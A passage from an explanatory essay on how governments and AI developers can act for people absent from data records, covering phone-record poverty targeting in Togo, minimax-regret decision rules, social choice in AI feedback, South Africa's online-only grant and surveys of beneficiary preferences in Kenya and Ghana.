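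The correlation across districts was just as high when the comparison included households without phones. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that where phone use is similar across regions, the method closely approximates the whole country's distribution of wealth. They are right about which districts are richer. But the correlation can't rule out an error in the estimated level of wealth, because it would stay the same if leaving out people without phones made every district look richer by the same amount.

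### Satellite maps and Togo's cash payments

Satellites photograph places whether or not the people there own phones. To make a poverty map, researchers train a model on images of places where interviewers have already measured wealth, then apply it to places they haven't visited. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how the government of Togo used such a map during the COVID-19 pandemic. The map showed the estimated average wealth of each 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square. Its makers had trained their model on Demographic and Health Surveys from neighbouring countries, so losing those surveys would eventually make such maps less reliable.

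Aiken and colleagues averaged the map over Togo's cantons, the country's smallest administrative units, and found a correlation of 0.57 with consumption in a household survey. The true correlation could be higher, because the survey had few households in many cantons. But even a perfect map of this kind would not distinguish a rich household from a poor one in the same square.

The government therefore combined the map with phone records. It had launched a cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, at first for informal workers around the capital. To extend it to poor people in the countryside, it needed to choose recipients quickly, and it had no register of who was poor. The rural programme, which the charity GiveDirectly helped to run, worked as follows:

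1. The satellite map ranked Togo's 397 cantons, and the government chose the 100 poorest.
2. In September 2020, interviewers phoned subscribers who seemed to live in these cantons. They completed 8,915 usable interviews about subjects such as possessions, from which the researchers estimated each person's daily consumption.
3. The researchers matched the interviews to phone records and trained a model to predict consumption from about a thousand features of phone use.
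4. The model gave each subscriber in the area a poverty score. The money would cover 29% of people, so the poorest 29% by this score qualified.
5. People applied by dialling a number on any phone and entering their voter ID. Those who qualified received monthly payments through mobile money, which works on basic phones.

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rural programme had paid 138,589 people by August 2021. Women received about $15.50 a month and men about $13.

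The phone predictions had a correlation of only 0.41 with estimated consumption, and predictions based solely on the location of people's calls reached 0.35. Much of the model's accuracy therefore came from information about where people lived.

### Who was left out

The usual measure of such a programme is its exclusion error, the share of the poorest people it wrongly rejects. In the 2022 study, Aiken and colleagues compared methods for finding the poorest 29% of people, both in the rural programme and in a hypothetical national one.

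| Method of choosing recipients | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Informal workers first (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger regions) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
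| Proxy means test | Not available | 37% |

In the rural programme, the phone method found 47% of the poorest people, compared with 30% for a lottery and 41% for the best alternative available at the time. It still missed more than half of them. A proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from a dozen facts such as its possessions, would have done better nationally, but it requires those facts about every household, which Togo didn't have. The test's 37% is also optimistic, because it assumes that the test is perfectly up to date.

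The rural errors are approximate because the 2020 interviews did not measure consumption directly. The researchers instead judged each method against an estimate that explains about 48% of the variation in consumption.

The table covers only people with phone records. In Togo's 2018–2019 household survey, 65% of adults owned a phone. In rural areas, 71% of men and 33% of women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was not systematically more likely to reject poor women than poor men, but this comparison could not include women without phones. Households that gave interviewers no phone number consumed an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for households that gave one. Some may have had a phone and refused to share the number, but the method probably missed many of the people it was meant to find.

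Owning a phone was not enough either. About 40% of registered voters in the chosen cantons tried to apply, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. If the poorest voters were as likely as others to apply and succeed, and the model then accepted 47% of them, the programme would have reached

$$0.40 \times 0.72 \times 0.47 \approx 14\%$$

of the poorest voters in those cantons. This is a rough figure, because these obstacles overlap and may be worse for poor people. A better model could fix only part of the problem, since even one that made no mistakes would have reached 29%.

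The model also needed recent interviews. When either the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were truly among the poorest fell by 10% to 14%. A drop that large would cancel most of the method's advantage over choosing the poorest places.

Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared phone records with two other common ways to identify poor households in Bangladesh: proxy means tests, and asking community members who is poor. They used detailed surveys of 5,000 households as part of a programme to find the 22,000 poorest of 106,000 households. Proxy means tests were the most accurate. Phone records were more cost-effective when the budget was small relative to the number of households to check, since visiting every household uses money that could go to recipients. Using data on programmes around the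 world, they estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

### Wealth, hunger and wants

A household's wealth changes slowly, and much of it shows in where people live and how they use their phones. Hunger and distress are harder to detect. In the Novissi programme, a lottery decided which of 49,083 eligible people would be paid first. Aiken and colleagues (2023) then surveyed both groups by phone and found that the payments had slightly improved food security, mental health and people's view of their own economic status, by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations.

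Estimates from phone records did not show similar effects. The records predicted poverty about as well as in earlier studies, but they were much worse at predicting food security, mental health or perceived status. One reason is that everyone in the study was poor and most lived in similar places, so the model had few differences to learn from. The effects were also small. Satellite images have done better with larger changes. Aiken and colleagues cite a study in Kenya where images of housing gave similar, though noisier, estimates of the effect of $1,000 payments.

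These studies did not test whether traces can reveal what people want. Blumenstock and colleagues suggest that their method might also predict opinions, because researchers can apply it to any survey question. But its accuracy ranged from quite good, for whether a household had a fridge, to no better than chance for some questions. To predict opinions, a model would also need real answers to learn from, as a simulated respondent fine-tuned on surveys does.

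Some phone records include people's choices. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) lists what Togo's operators record about each mobile money payment, including the sender, the recipient, the amount and both people's balances. (People may object to governments and researchers using records this detailed.) A man who sends his mother a third of his balance every month may value supporting her, or he may be repaying her for a motorcycle, and the record would look the same either way.

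### An unpaved yard

Suppose a satellite image shows a house with a bare earth yard, and a government wants to know whether the family would like the yard paved. They may prefer earth because they grow vegetables and keep chickens. They may want paving but be unable to afford it. Or they may have the money but be unwilling to spend it on the yard because their landlord could evict them next year.

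Assume that half of all families want paving. Among families who could afford it and are sure of staying, 95% of those who want paving have paved, and so have 5% of those who don't. If the government knows that this family is in that group, the bare yard lowers the chance that they want paving from 50% to 5%. But if they could not have afforded it, the yard would be bare either way, and the chance stays at 50%.

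An estimate of wealth from phone records can therefore help the government avoid mistaking the state of the yard for a choice, just as a map of the roads would have helped prevent that mistake about the villager who rarely visited the clinic. But the government still knows no more about what this family wants than it did before it looked at the yard.

Insecure tenure is even harder to detect. Suppose two equally rich families each value paving at 1 point a year, and paving costs 5 points. A family that expects to stay for ten years would gain 5 points by paving, so the softmax model with β = 1 gives a 99% chance that they pave. A family that expects to leave after two years would lose 3 points, and the chance falls to 5%. Neither phone records nor an image of the house would show who holds the title to the land. The second family may need a secure lease from the government, while the first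 needs nothing from it.

Novissi largely avoided this problem by paying cash. The government had to estimate who was poor, but each recipient could decide whether to spend the money on food, school fees or cement. Cash doesn't work for things a whole village must share, such as a road or a public office.

### When people know that the records matter

Traces are most useful when people leave them without thinking about who will use them. Once a record is used to decide who gets money, people have a reason to change it.

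Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, studied how people change their phone use when money depends on it. In Kenya, 1,557 people installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers offered some of them up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income, and others could earn money by seeming intelligent, for example. In separate trials, the researchers paid people to change particular habits and measured how readily they did so. People found it easier to change the calls and texts they sent than those they received, and easier to change their texting than their calling.

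When researchers told participants how the decision rule worked, the predictions of standard models became 23% less accurate on average. The predictions of a model that gave less weight to easily changed habits became only about 8% less accurate. This is a substantial improvement, but building such a model requires an experiment to measure how easily people can change each habit, and the results may differ between countries or as phones change.

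People also change what they tell officials. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in which adding a census question about flat-screen televisions made people underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. After local officials in Colombia learned the rule for deciding who qualified for benefits, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

In Russell's assistance game, observation helps because the person and the robot have the same goal. In a payment programme with a limited budget, applicants' goals can conflict with the programme's, because each applicant wants to qualify even if someone else is poorer. If Togo paid families with unpaved yards, some who wanted paving would put it off, and a system that learned from satellite images would wrongly infer that they now preferred bare earth.

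## Acting for people whose preferences are unknown

A government may weight its records, run simulations and study satellite images, and still not know what its unrecorded citizens want. Even so, it has to decide whether to close the public offices, and leaving them open in the meantime is also a decision.

### Four ways to treat missing people

The government could ignore unrecorded people and go by the 60% of recorded people who favour an online service, or it could assume that unrecorded people resemble recorded ones. Either way it replaces the offices, because leaving someone out of an average has the same effect as assuming that they hold the average view. Weighting also assumes that unrecorded people resemble recorded ones, but does so more carefully. The first two options do differ when a decision depends on a total. If a health ministry counts requests to decide how many clinics to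 build, it treats anyone who sends no request as wanting no clinic.

A cautious government could judge each option by how badly it might turn out compared with today. Support for the online service could be as low as 45.6%, so this government would keep the offices. With 24% of people missing from the records, it would reject any change that fewer than about 66% of recorded people favour. This rule protects whatever already exists, so if an earlier government had closed the offices, this one would keep them closed.

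Finally, the government could put off the decision until it has asked people what they prefer. The current arrangement would stay in place in the meantime, which is fine if everyone can reach an office but much worse if some people already can't get the service.

### Minimax regret with equal stakes

Minimax regret is less pessimistic than assuming the worst. A system following this rule chooses the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best action.

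Suppose everyone who favours the online service would gain 1 point from it and everyone else would lose 1. If a share p of the population is in favour, the average effect is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The bounds on support were 45.6% and 69.6%, so the effect lies between −0.088 and +0.392 points per head. Replacing the offices could therefore leave people up to 0.088 points per head worse off than keeping them, while keeping them could forgo a gain of up to 0.392. Under minimax regret, the government would choose the option with the smaller maximum shortfall, which is to replace the offices.

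Economists call this situation ambiguity. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for turning data into policy, distinguishes it from ordinary uncertainty. Here the range of possible effects includes both gains and losses, so more data of the same kind would not settle the choice, which depends on the decision rule.

With equal stakes, the minimax-regret choice is always the one that the recorded majority favours. If a share m of people are missing and a share r of recorded people are in favour, the midpoint of the bounds is (1 − m)r + m/2, which is above one half exactly when r is. If the record covered only 1% of the population and 51% of those people were in favour, the choice would be to close the offices. The worst shortfalls would be almost equally large, at 0.9898 for closing them and 0.9902 for keeping them.

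### When unrecorded people have more to lose

Counting supporters gives every gain and loss the same weight. An online service, for example, might save one person a bus trip but leave another, who can't use it, without her pension.

Suppose recorded people would gain 1 point each on average, and each unrecorded person might gain 1 or lose up to 10. The average effect then lies between

$$0.76 \times 1 + 0.24 \times 1 = +1.00$$

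and

$$0.76 \times 1 - 0.24 \times 10 = -1.64$$

Replacing the offices could fall short by 1.64 points per head, and keeping them by 1.00, so minimax regret now favours keeping them.

| How the government decides | Equal stakes | Unequal stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores unrecorded people, or assumes they resemble recorded people | Replace | Replace |
| Assumes the worst compared with today | Keep | Keep |
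| Minimises its worst regret | Replace | Keep |

Both columns have the same record, with 60% in favour and the same bounds on support. They differ only in the intensity of people's needs, which a count of preferences cannot measure.

The choice of 10 points as the largest possible loss partly decides the outcome. If the figure were below about 7.3, the rule would favour replacing the offices, and a campaigner could block any policy by imagining a large enough disaster. The government should therefore tie the figure to something it can check, such as the value of the pensions that people collect at the offices. Ignoring unrecorded people also means choosing a number, because it amounts to assuming that they gain 1 point each.

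Minimax regret also doesn't account for how likely each outcome is. If the government had good evidence that only 2% of unrecorded people would lose 10 points and the rest would gain 1, it should replace the offices, because unrecorded people would gain 0.78 points on average. The rule is for cases where no such evidence exists.

A government may also be able to replace some offices and keep others. If it replaced 38% of them, chosen at random, its worst shortfall would be about 0.62 points per head whichever extreme turned out to be true (0.62 × 1.00 or 0.38 × 1.64). *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) considers the case where the data tell us nothing about the effect. In that case, tossing a coin to decide whether to treat the whole country has the same worst average regret as treating exactly half the population. But if large mistakes are more than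 proportionally bad, so that regret should be squared, treating half is better.

Replacing some of the offices would still hurt people in the affected districts, but it would also reveal something about them if somebody counted the people who stopped claiming.

### When a survey is worth its cost

Suppose the government asks 200 randomly chosen unrecorded people what they would gain or lose, all of them answer accurately, and it then follows the estimate. Individual answers between +1 and −10 have a standard deviation of at most 5.5. The estimated national effect would therefore typically be off by no more than

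$$0.24 \times \frac{5.5}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.09$$

points per head. An error this small is likely to produce the wrong decision only when the true effect is close to zero, and then the mistake costs little. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the worst expected shortfall is 0.17 times the typical error, or about 0.016, compared with 1.00 for deciding without asking. In a country of 100 million where each point is worth $1, that reduces the worst shortfall from $100 million to $1.6 million. At $500 an interview, the survey would cost $100,000.

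Asking isn't always worthwhile. If nobody could lose more than 3 points, the worst possible effect would still be positive (0.76 − 0.72 = +0.04), so no answer could change the decision. Asking may also take too long. The delay from a six-month survey hardly matters for a policy that will last ten years, but it could be disastrous for deciding where to send flood warnings this season.

The calculation also depends on people responding. If only half of the 200 do, the non-respondents represent 12% of the population, and each person in that 12% might gain 1 point or lose 10. The remaining range is 0.12 × 11 = 1.32 points wide, so the government could still fall short by as much as 0.66 points.

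### Social choice with absent voters

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use its methods to decide who gives feedback on AI systems, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. Most of the theory's best-known results assume a fixed list of voters, so they don't determine who should be on it.

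Konczak and Lang (2005) call an option a necessary winner if it wins however we fill in the missing votes, and a possible winner if it wins in at least one way of filling them in. If 60% of the recorded 76% support the online service, both it and the staffed offices are possible winners. The online service would be a necessary winner if its recorded support were above 66%, the threshold the cautious government used.

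*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results about training on preference data. In an idealised case, fitting one reward function to everybody's comparisons ranks answers by the Borda rule, which scores an answer by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. Under this rule, people can never get a worse result by adding their honest rankings, so being left out of the data can hurt a group but never help it.

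If developers first settle each comparison by majority, the method becomes the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options, rules of this type sometimes give a voter a worse result for taking part than for staying away.

Comparisons also hide how strongly the people who do take part feel about the options. Imagine two populations that choose between the online service and the offices according to the softmax model with β = 1. In the first, everyone would gain 0.41 from the online service, so each person has a 60% chance of picking it. In the second, 82% of people would gain 1 and 18% would lose 10. Those who would gain have a 73% chance of picking it and those who would lose almost never do, so the overall rate is also 60%. The average effect of the online service is +0.41 in the first population and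 −0.98 in the second, but a system that receives one anonymous choice from each person cannot distinguish them.

Asking each person twice can help. Halpern and colleagues explain that a single comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. But when asked again, people who don't care will often change their answer, while people with strong views will repeat it. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strong their preferences are.

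Halpern and colleagues report that without such information, any method that uses only one comparison per rater could end up with only about a tenth of the achievable average welfare if values range from 0 to 1 and β is 20. Standard reward learning could end up with about a twentieth or less. These are approximate worst cases, and ordinary results may be much better. Like the limit on a personalised system's error, these figures assume that the raters are a random sample of the people the system will serve.

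### How a record becomes narrower

A system that serves the people in its records well may drive others away, which makes the next record less representative. Suppose 60 users of an online service want a faster form and 40 want a telephone helpline. The designers follow the majority and close the helpline, and half of the 40 stop using the service. In the next set of data, 75% of users want the faster form. The designers then remove the help pages, half of the remaining 20 leave, and the figure rises to 86%. It has risen only because people left, not because anyone changed their mind, but the designers seem to have growing evidence that they were right.

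Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) showed mathematically that when users leave because a system works badly for them, training it to minimise average error can make it unfair even if it started out fair. They proposed instead protecting the worst-served users in each round of training, which can be done without knowing which group anyone belongs to.

Training can also exaggerate a majority before anyone leaves, which Halpern and colleagues call preference collapse. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Reward learning scores the first answer about 0.41 higher than the second, and further training multiplies its odds by exp(k × 0.41), where k is the strength of the training. With k = 1, the model gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With k = 5 it does so 88% of the time, and with k =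 10 it does so 98% of the time, so users who prefer the second answer would hardly ever see it.

The cycle isn't inevitable. People may learn to use a service, relatives may help them, and some who leave may come back when it improves. Designers can't detect the problem from a log of current users, but they can look for it by comparing those users with an outside count of everyone the service is for.

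### South Africa's online-only grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. It pays 370 rand a month, or about $21 according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online. The social security agency checks applicants' bank accounts and rejects anyone who received more than 624 rand that month, whatever the money was for.

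*Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 900 people below the poverty line who had missed at least one of three monthly payments. The researchers judged that an average of 76% were eligible each month. They deliberately looked for people who had missed payments, so this is not a national exclusion rate. They surveyed only 112 people in person, so they think they probably underestimated the effect of digital barriers.

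A quarter of respondents who had never received the grant had not applied, although about 70% of those non-applicants were eligible. Some didn't think they qualified (23%), some didn't know how to apply (18%), and some had no device to apply on (15%). A system that measured demand by applications would count none of them as wanting the money.

The bank checks lacked context. One respondent's mother sewed clothes for members of her church and sometimes had them pay into the respondent's account. Howson and colleagues found that 71% of rejections cited another source of income, but judged that only 24% of respondents had too much money to qualify. An appeal repeated the automated checks, and applicants could not submit new evidence. Of the respondents who had applied, 84% had appealed at least once, and only 5.3% reported ever winning. Some interviewees never appealed because they had heard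 it made no difference.

The approval numbers then influenced the budget. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judgment on the grant, recounts that 14 million people applied in March 2023 and the agency approved 8.3 million. The Treasury responded by cutting the grant's budget from 44 billion to 36 billion rand. The budget also influenced approvals. Howson told Daily Maverick, in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026), that officials added the barriers after the Treasury had set the budget, to keep the number of recipients within it. Approvals were therefore a poor measure of need from the start.

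Judge Leonard Twala ruled in January 2025 that the state had no reasonable justification for making poor people apply only online. The government appealed, arguing that public money needs safeguards against fraud and that applicants can use free call centres and self-help kiosks, according to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026). It also warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to 139 billion rand a year, according to allAfrica's report on the hearing, *South Africa*. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026 and reserved judgment. Limited money might justify paying fewer people, but it does not explain why those excluded should be people without smartphones.

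### Fingerprints and food rations in India

India's experience suggests that identity checks can cut fraud and still exclude many people. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examines the introduction of stricter biometric checks in the state of Jharkhand for India's largest welfare programme, which provides subsidised food. The checks used Aadhaar, the national identity system. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

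The size of the benefit is disputed. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published in Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors object that summaries of the study wrongly gave the impression that there was experimental evidence that biometric checks had reduced theft from the programme. This objection does not apply to the number of people who lost access.

A system that learned from the programme's sales records could wrongly conclude from a failed fingerprint scan that a family no longer wanted rations, much as it could misread the villager's absence from the clinic.

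### Why standing does not depend on a record

If a fire destroyed a village's registers, the villagers would still need clean water as much as before. Officials would owe them just as much despite knowing less about them. Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that having interests makes it possible to have rights, and Peter Singer has argued that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. A farmer who has never been online has interests on any plausible account.

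Some philosophers set a more demanding test. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), based morality on cooperation for mutual benefit, which leaves out people who can't contribute. Many philosophers consider this a strong reason to reject his view. But even Gauthier's test would include the farmer and every other unrecorded person who works or cares for someone, because they all contribute.

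Infants and some people with severe cognitive disabilities present a different problem, because they may have no preferences about public offices. Records of an infant's life mostly show the choices of adults. A parent's nappy purchases, for example, are evidence of what the parent prefers but reveal little about the baby.

What we owe people whose preferences are unknown depends partly on what makes a life go well. On preference-based accounts, a life goes well when people get what they want. On interest-based accounts, some things, such as health and affection, are good for people whether or not they want them. Preference-based accounts can explain why a baby who hates injections should have one, since she would hate measles more. It is harder for them to explain why lead in her drinking water is bad for her. She may feel nothing from small amounts, and if the lead limits her development,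 she may grow up without wanting the abilities she lost. A defender of these accounts could appeal to what she would have wanted if she had developed normally, but working that out requires a view about what normal development is and why it matters, and that view relies on a claim about her interests.

Interest-based accounts have the opposite weakness, because they make it easy to overlook what people want. Someone who cannot speak may still turn towards music or push away a food, and a carer who knows them well can often tell what they mean. In 2014 the United Nations committee on disability rights said that when nobody can establish an adult's wishes, decision-makers should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than their best interests. English law still uses best interests, but requires decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes.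 The committee's approach guards against paternalism, but if someone has never expressed a wish that others could interpret, the interpretation may be little more than the carer's own opinion.

Interests can also help to show how much is at stake for people whose preferences are merely unknown. The government can see that losing a pension would hurt an unrecorded pensioner more than a bus fare would hurt someone else, even if it doesn't know what she prefers. T. M. Scanlon made a related point in "Preference and Urgency" (1975). A man might be willing to go hungry to build a monument to his god, but his claim to other people's help with the monument is still weaker than his claim to help with getting food would be. On this view, the government should give the pension a lot of weight even if some recorded people feel just as strongly about avoiding queues.

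Knowing that the pensioner needs her money doesn't settle how she should get it. She might prefer a permanent office, a monthly visit from a clerk, or payments through her daughter's phone. She might also have good reasons for not wanting her daughter to handle the money.

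## Asking people directly, and the case against recording everyone

The simplest way to learn how the pensioner would like to collect her money is to ask her. The alternative is to record more of what she and everybody else do, until nobody is missing from the data. Asking takes longer, but it is much less intrusive.

### Weighing lives against income in Kenya and Ghana

GiveWell, an American non-profit, recommends charities by estimating how much good each one does per dollar, so it has to compare benefits as different as saving a child's life and raising a poor family's income. For years it based these comparisons on the median of its staff's judgments. In 2019 it paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to ask people like those the charities serve how they value such benefits.

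*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,820 adults in four regions of Kenya and Ghana. The researchers chose the regions for their poverty and high child mortality, picked villages at random within them, and asked community leaders to help identify poor households. Average consumption was $329 per person a year, and more than half of the respondents could not read and write.

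Interviewers first described a disease that gives people a 20 in 1,000 chance of dying over ten years, and a medicine that lowers this to 15 in 1,000. They asked what each respondent would pay for the medicine, in instalments if necessary. The average was $393, adjusted for local prices. Dividing this by the reduction in risk gives the "value of a statistical life", which governments use to decide how much to spend on safety:

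$$\frac{393}{0.005} \approx \$78{,}600$$

Interviewers also asked respondents to choose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme might save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families, while another saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. Interviewers raised the number of payments to find how many more it took for a respondent to choose the programme that saved one fewer child. Redfern and colleagues estimated values from these choices with the softmax model, which economists call a logit model.

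GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) converts the results to a common unit, which is doubling one person's consumption for a year.

| Source of the estimate | Saving a child under 5 | Saving someone aged 5 or over |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights, August 2019 | 47 | 85 |
| What respondents would pay | 143 | 118 |
| Choices between programmes | 318 | 167 |

In IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, respondents put a higher value on saving lives than GiveWell had, and they reversed GiveWell's ranking by placing young children above older people. The paper's central estimates, which combine its methods, were 4.9 times the GiveWell staff median for young children and 1.7 times for everyone else. The usual method for countries without surveys, which scales American figures down by income, would also have given far too low an estimate. It predicts about $14,000 for this population,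 although cruder rules of thumb predict $76,000 or more.

### When people refuse the trade

About 38% of respondents chose to save the extra child however much cash the other programme offered, up to $10 million. The share was 24% in Kenya and 52% in Ghana. These answers set no upper limit on the value of a life, so the average has no upper limit either. The median has an upper limit in Kenya but not in Ghana, where more than half of respondents always chose to save the child.

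Some respondents who refused said that life was sacred and that no sum of money could compare with it. Others doubted that officials would hand out the cash properly or that families would spend it well, which is an opinion about cash programmes and not about the value of a life. Both groups made the same recorded choice, so the researchers could tell the two groups apart only because they had asked some people to explain.

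The model also gave a negative value to saving someone over 40, because so many respondents always chose to save younger people. No respondent argued that older people's deaths were a good thing, and Redfern and colleagues advise against taking the result literally.

The questions about risk were harder still. GiveWell reports that only 34% of respondents could say whether 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was the larger risk of death, fewer than would have got it right by guessing. People who were first asked about a risk reduction of 5 in 1,000 offered $452 on average, while those first asked about 10 in 1,000 offered $668, only 48% more for twice the benefit. In an earlier pilot, people would pay only twice as much for a medicine that was thirty times as effective. IDinsight would therefore have found a much lower value of life if it had asked about a larger reduction in risk.

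Redfern and colleagues left out the 37% of respondents who showed a poor grasp of probability. This is sensible, but the estimate therefore excludes people who find such questions hard, even though an interviewer went to their homes. The choices between programmes were easier to understand, and 88% of respondents passed the checks for the questions about lives and cash.

IDinsight tried again in 2025 with small pilots in Kenya and India, reported in *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. About a quarter of the Kenyan respondents still would not trade a child's life for any number of cash payments. Giving people time to think, and other techniques for making answers more realistic, did not make the answers more consistent. When the choice was between cash and a young woman's access to family planning, almost nobody chose the cash.

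The Kenyan result hardly changed in six years, so the refusals are probably not mistakes. They may express a firm moral view or a firm dislike of the question. IDinsight suggests having people discuss such choices in groups, which is closer to how villages make real decisions.

### How much the answers counted

GiveWell provisionally set the value of averting a death at 100 for all ages, above its old figures but below the respondents'. GiveWell (2020) then revised the relative value of averting deaths at different ages, giving 60% of the weight to a survey of about 70 of its largest donors, 30% to years of life lost, and 10% to one staff member's earlier weights. Years of life lost is a standard health measure, used here partly as a stand-in for IDinsight's results.

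On this question, then, 70 donors counted at least twice as much as 1,820 people living in poverty. GiveWell had practical reasons. IDinsight had not asked about newborns, and its results for narrow age groups were erratic, with seven- and eight-year-olds valued far above children of six or nine. GiveWell also did not trust the answers to accurately reflect what people wanted. But asking people gives them little influence if someone else decides how far to believe their answers.

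According to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* (2019), the grant for the 2019 study was $474,374, or about $260 per respondent. Fieldwork accounted for only $104,214 of this, or $57 per respondent, and most of the rest paid for IDinsight's staff. Interviewing more people in the same places would therefore have cost much less per person. These figures exclude four earlier pilots.

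A survey can easily repay its cost if it corrects a large decision. GiveWell's *Survey Delivery Units* (2026) describes a $65 million water programme in which the charity's own monitoring had shown much more chlorination than an independent survey found. The survey lowered the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness from about seven times GiveWell's benchmark to about two times.

### Whom door-to-door surveys reach

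Afrobarometer, a research network, has surveyed people across Africa since 1999. Its paper *Africans support free movement but remain divided on immigration* (2026) draws on 50,961 face-to-face interviews in 38 countries. Respondents choose the language and don't need a phone or the ability to read. Interviewers have travelled by motorcycle, by horse and on foot, and Afrobarometer's *How we know what people think* (2023) describes a team that had to rebuild a bridge.

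Each country's sample is usually 1,200 or 2,400 adults. Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting* gives a margin of error of at most 2.8 points for the smaller size. That assumes a simple random sample, but Afrobarometer selects people in clusters. Neighbours often think alike, so the true margin is probably larger. The margin is also much larger for small groups. If herders are 2% of a country, a sample of 1,200 would include about 24 of them, and results for herders would have a margin of 20 points. Afrobarometer also sometimes leaves out areas that are too dangerous to visit.

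The Global Preferences Survey covered more of the world with fewer questions. Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) added questions about patience, risk, trust, generosity and reciprocity to a Gallup poll of 80,000 people in 76 countries. They had first tested the questions on German students and kept those that best predicted what the students did in experiments with real money. The answers varied much more within countries than between them, so knowing someone's nationality would tell you little about how patient or trusting they are.

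These surveys need steady funding, as became clear when American support for household surveys ended. They also measure only what their designers thought to ask.

### Interviews and deliberation run by AI

An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions of thousands of people at once. In Geiecke and Jaravel (2024), sociologists rated AI interviews conducted by text chat about as highly as those of an average human expert under the same conditions. The computing probably costs less than the few dollars that online participants usually receive. By comparison, the phone survey in Rwanda cost about $14 per person.

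Anthropic, an AI company, had its model Claude interview about 81,000 people. Wein (2026), in *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology*, points out that they were all existing users. If these users are 10 points more likely than adults in general to want something, their answers describe the world's adults about as accurately as 25 people chosen at random would. The interviews are much more informative about the users.

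Other projects use AI to help people deliberate. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs online dialogues in which about a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and vote on one another's answers. At Google DeepMind, Tessler and colleagues (2024) built a model that takes a group's opinions on a divisive subject and drafts a statement that everyone in the group might accept. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, and they preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This approach could suit the group discussions that IDinsight recommends, but so far most participants have been online.

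To reach people who are offline, someone would have to carry a tablet to their village or set up a number they could ring from a basic phone. Carrying a tablet brings back the cost of travel, and a phone number still leaves out people without phones. Either way, the model may be weaker in offline people's languages.

Wein argues that governments should ask citizens what they want before setting rules for AI, starting with the least connected. He works for IDinsight, which does this kind of research for clients, but his complaint about the order is reasonable. Kenya's constitution requires public participation in policymaking, yet he reports very little of it in the country's AI strategy.

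### What people don't tell an interviewer

In Kenya and Ghana, 94% of the people IDinsight approached completed the survey. Even if nothing were known about the other 6%, the upper and lower bounds on the share of people who would answer yes to a yes-or-no question would be only 6 percentage points apart, before allowing for sampling error, compared with 24 for the online record.

People who do answer may adjust what they say to suit the listener. Adida and colleagues (2016) found that respondents in Afrobarometer's surveys gave systematically different answers depending on whether the interviewer shared their ethnicity. The pensioner might not admit that she distrusts her daughter if the daughter is in the room. An AI interviewer could help with embarrassment, since Lucas and colleagues (2014) found that people disclosed more to a virtual interviewer when they believed no human was controlling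 it. It would not help if the pensioner had to borrow her daughter's phone, because the daughter might see her answers.

What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. IDinsight's respondents said they would pay a lot to reduce the risk of death, but poor households often buy little preventive medicine. Cohen and Dupas (2010) found that charging pregnant women in Kenya 60 cents for a mosquito net, instead of giving it away, lowered the share who took one by 60 percentage points.

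The purchases don't show that the answers were wrong. Like the villager who stayed away from the clinic, a woman who leaves without a net may lack the money that day or doubt that nets work. It would be better to ask her why.

### The case for recording more

More recording would avoid some of these problems. Records capture decisions in which people give something up, and they stay up to date without anyone having to visit. Togo could have found more poor households if it had already had a register of them. People who are not recorded can also lose influence. Blackman (2013) remarks in *The Dangers of Being Excluded from Big Data* that anonymity carries a risk of irrelevance.

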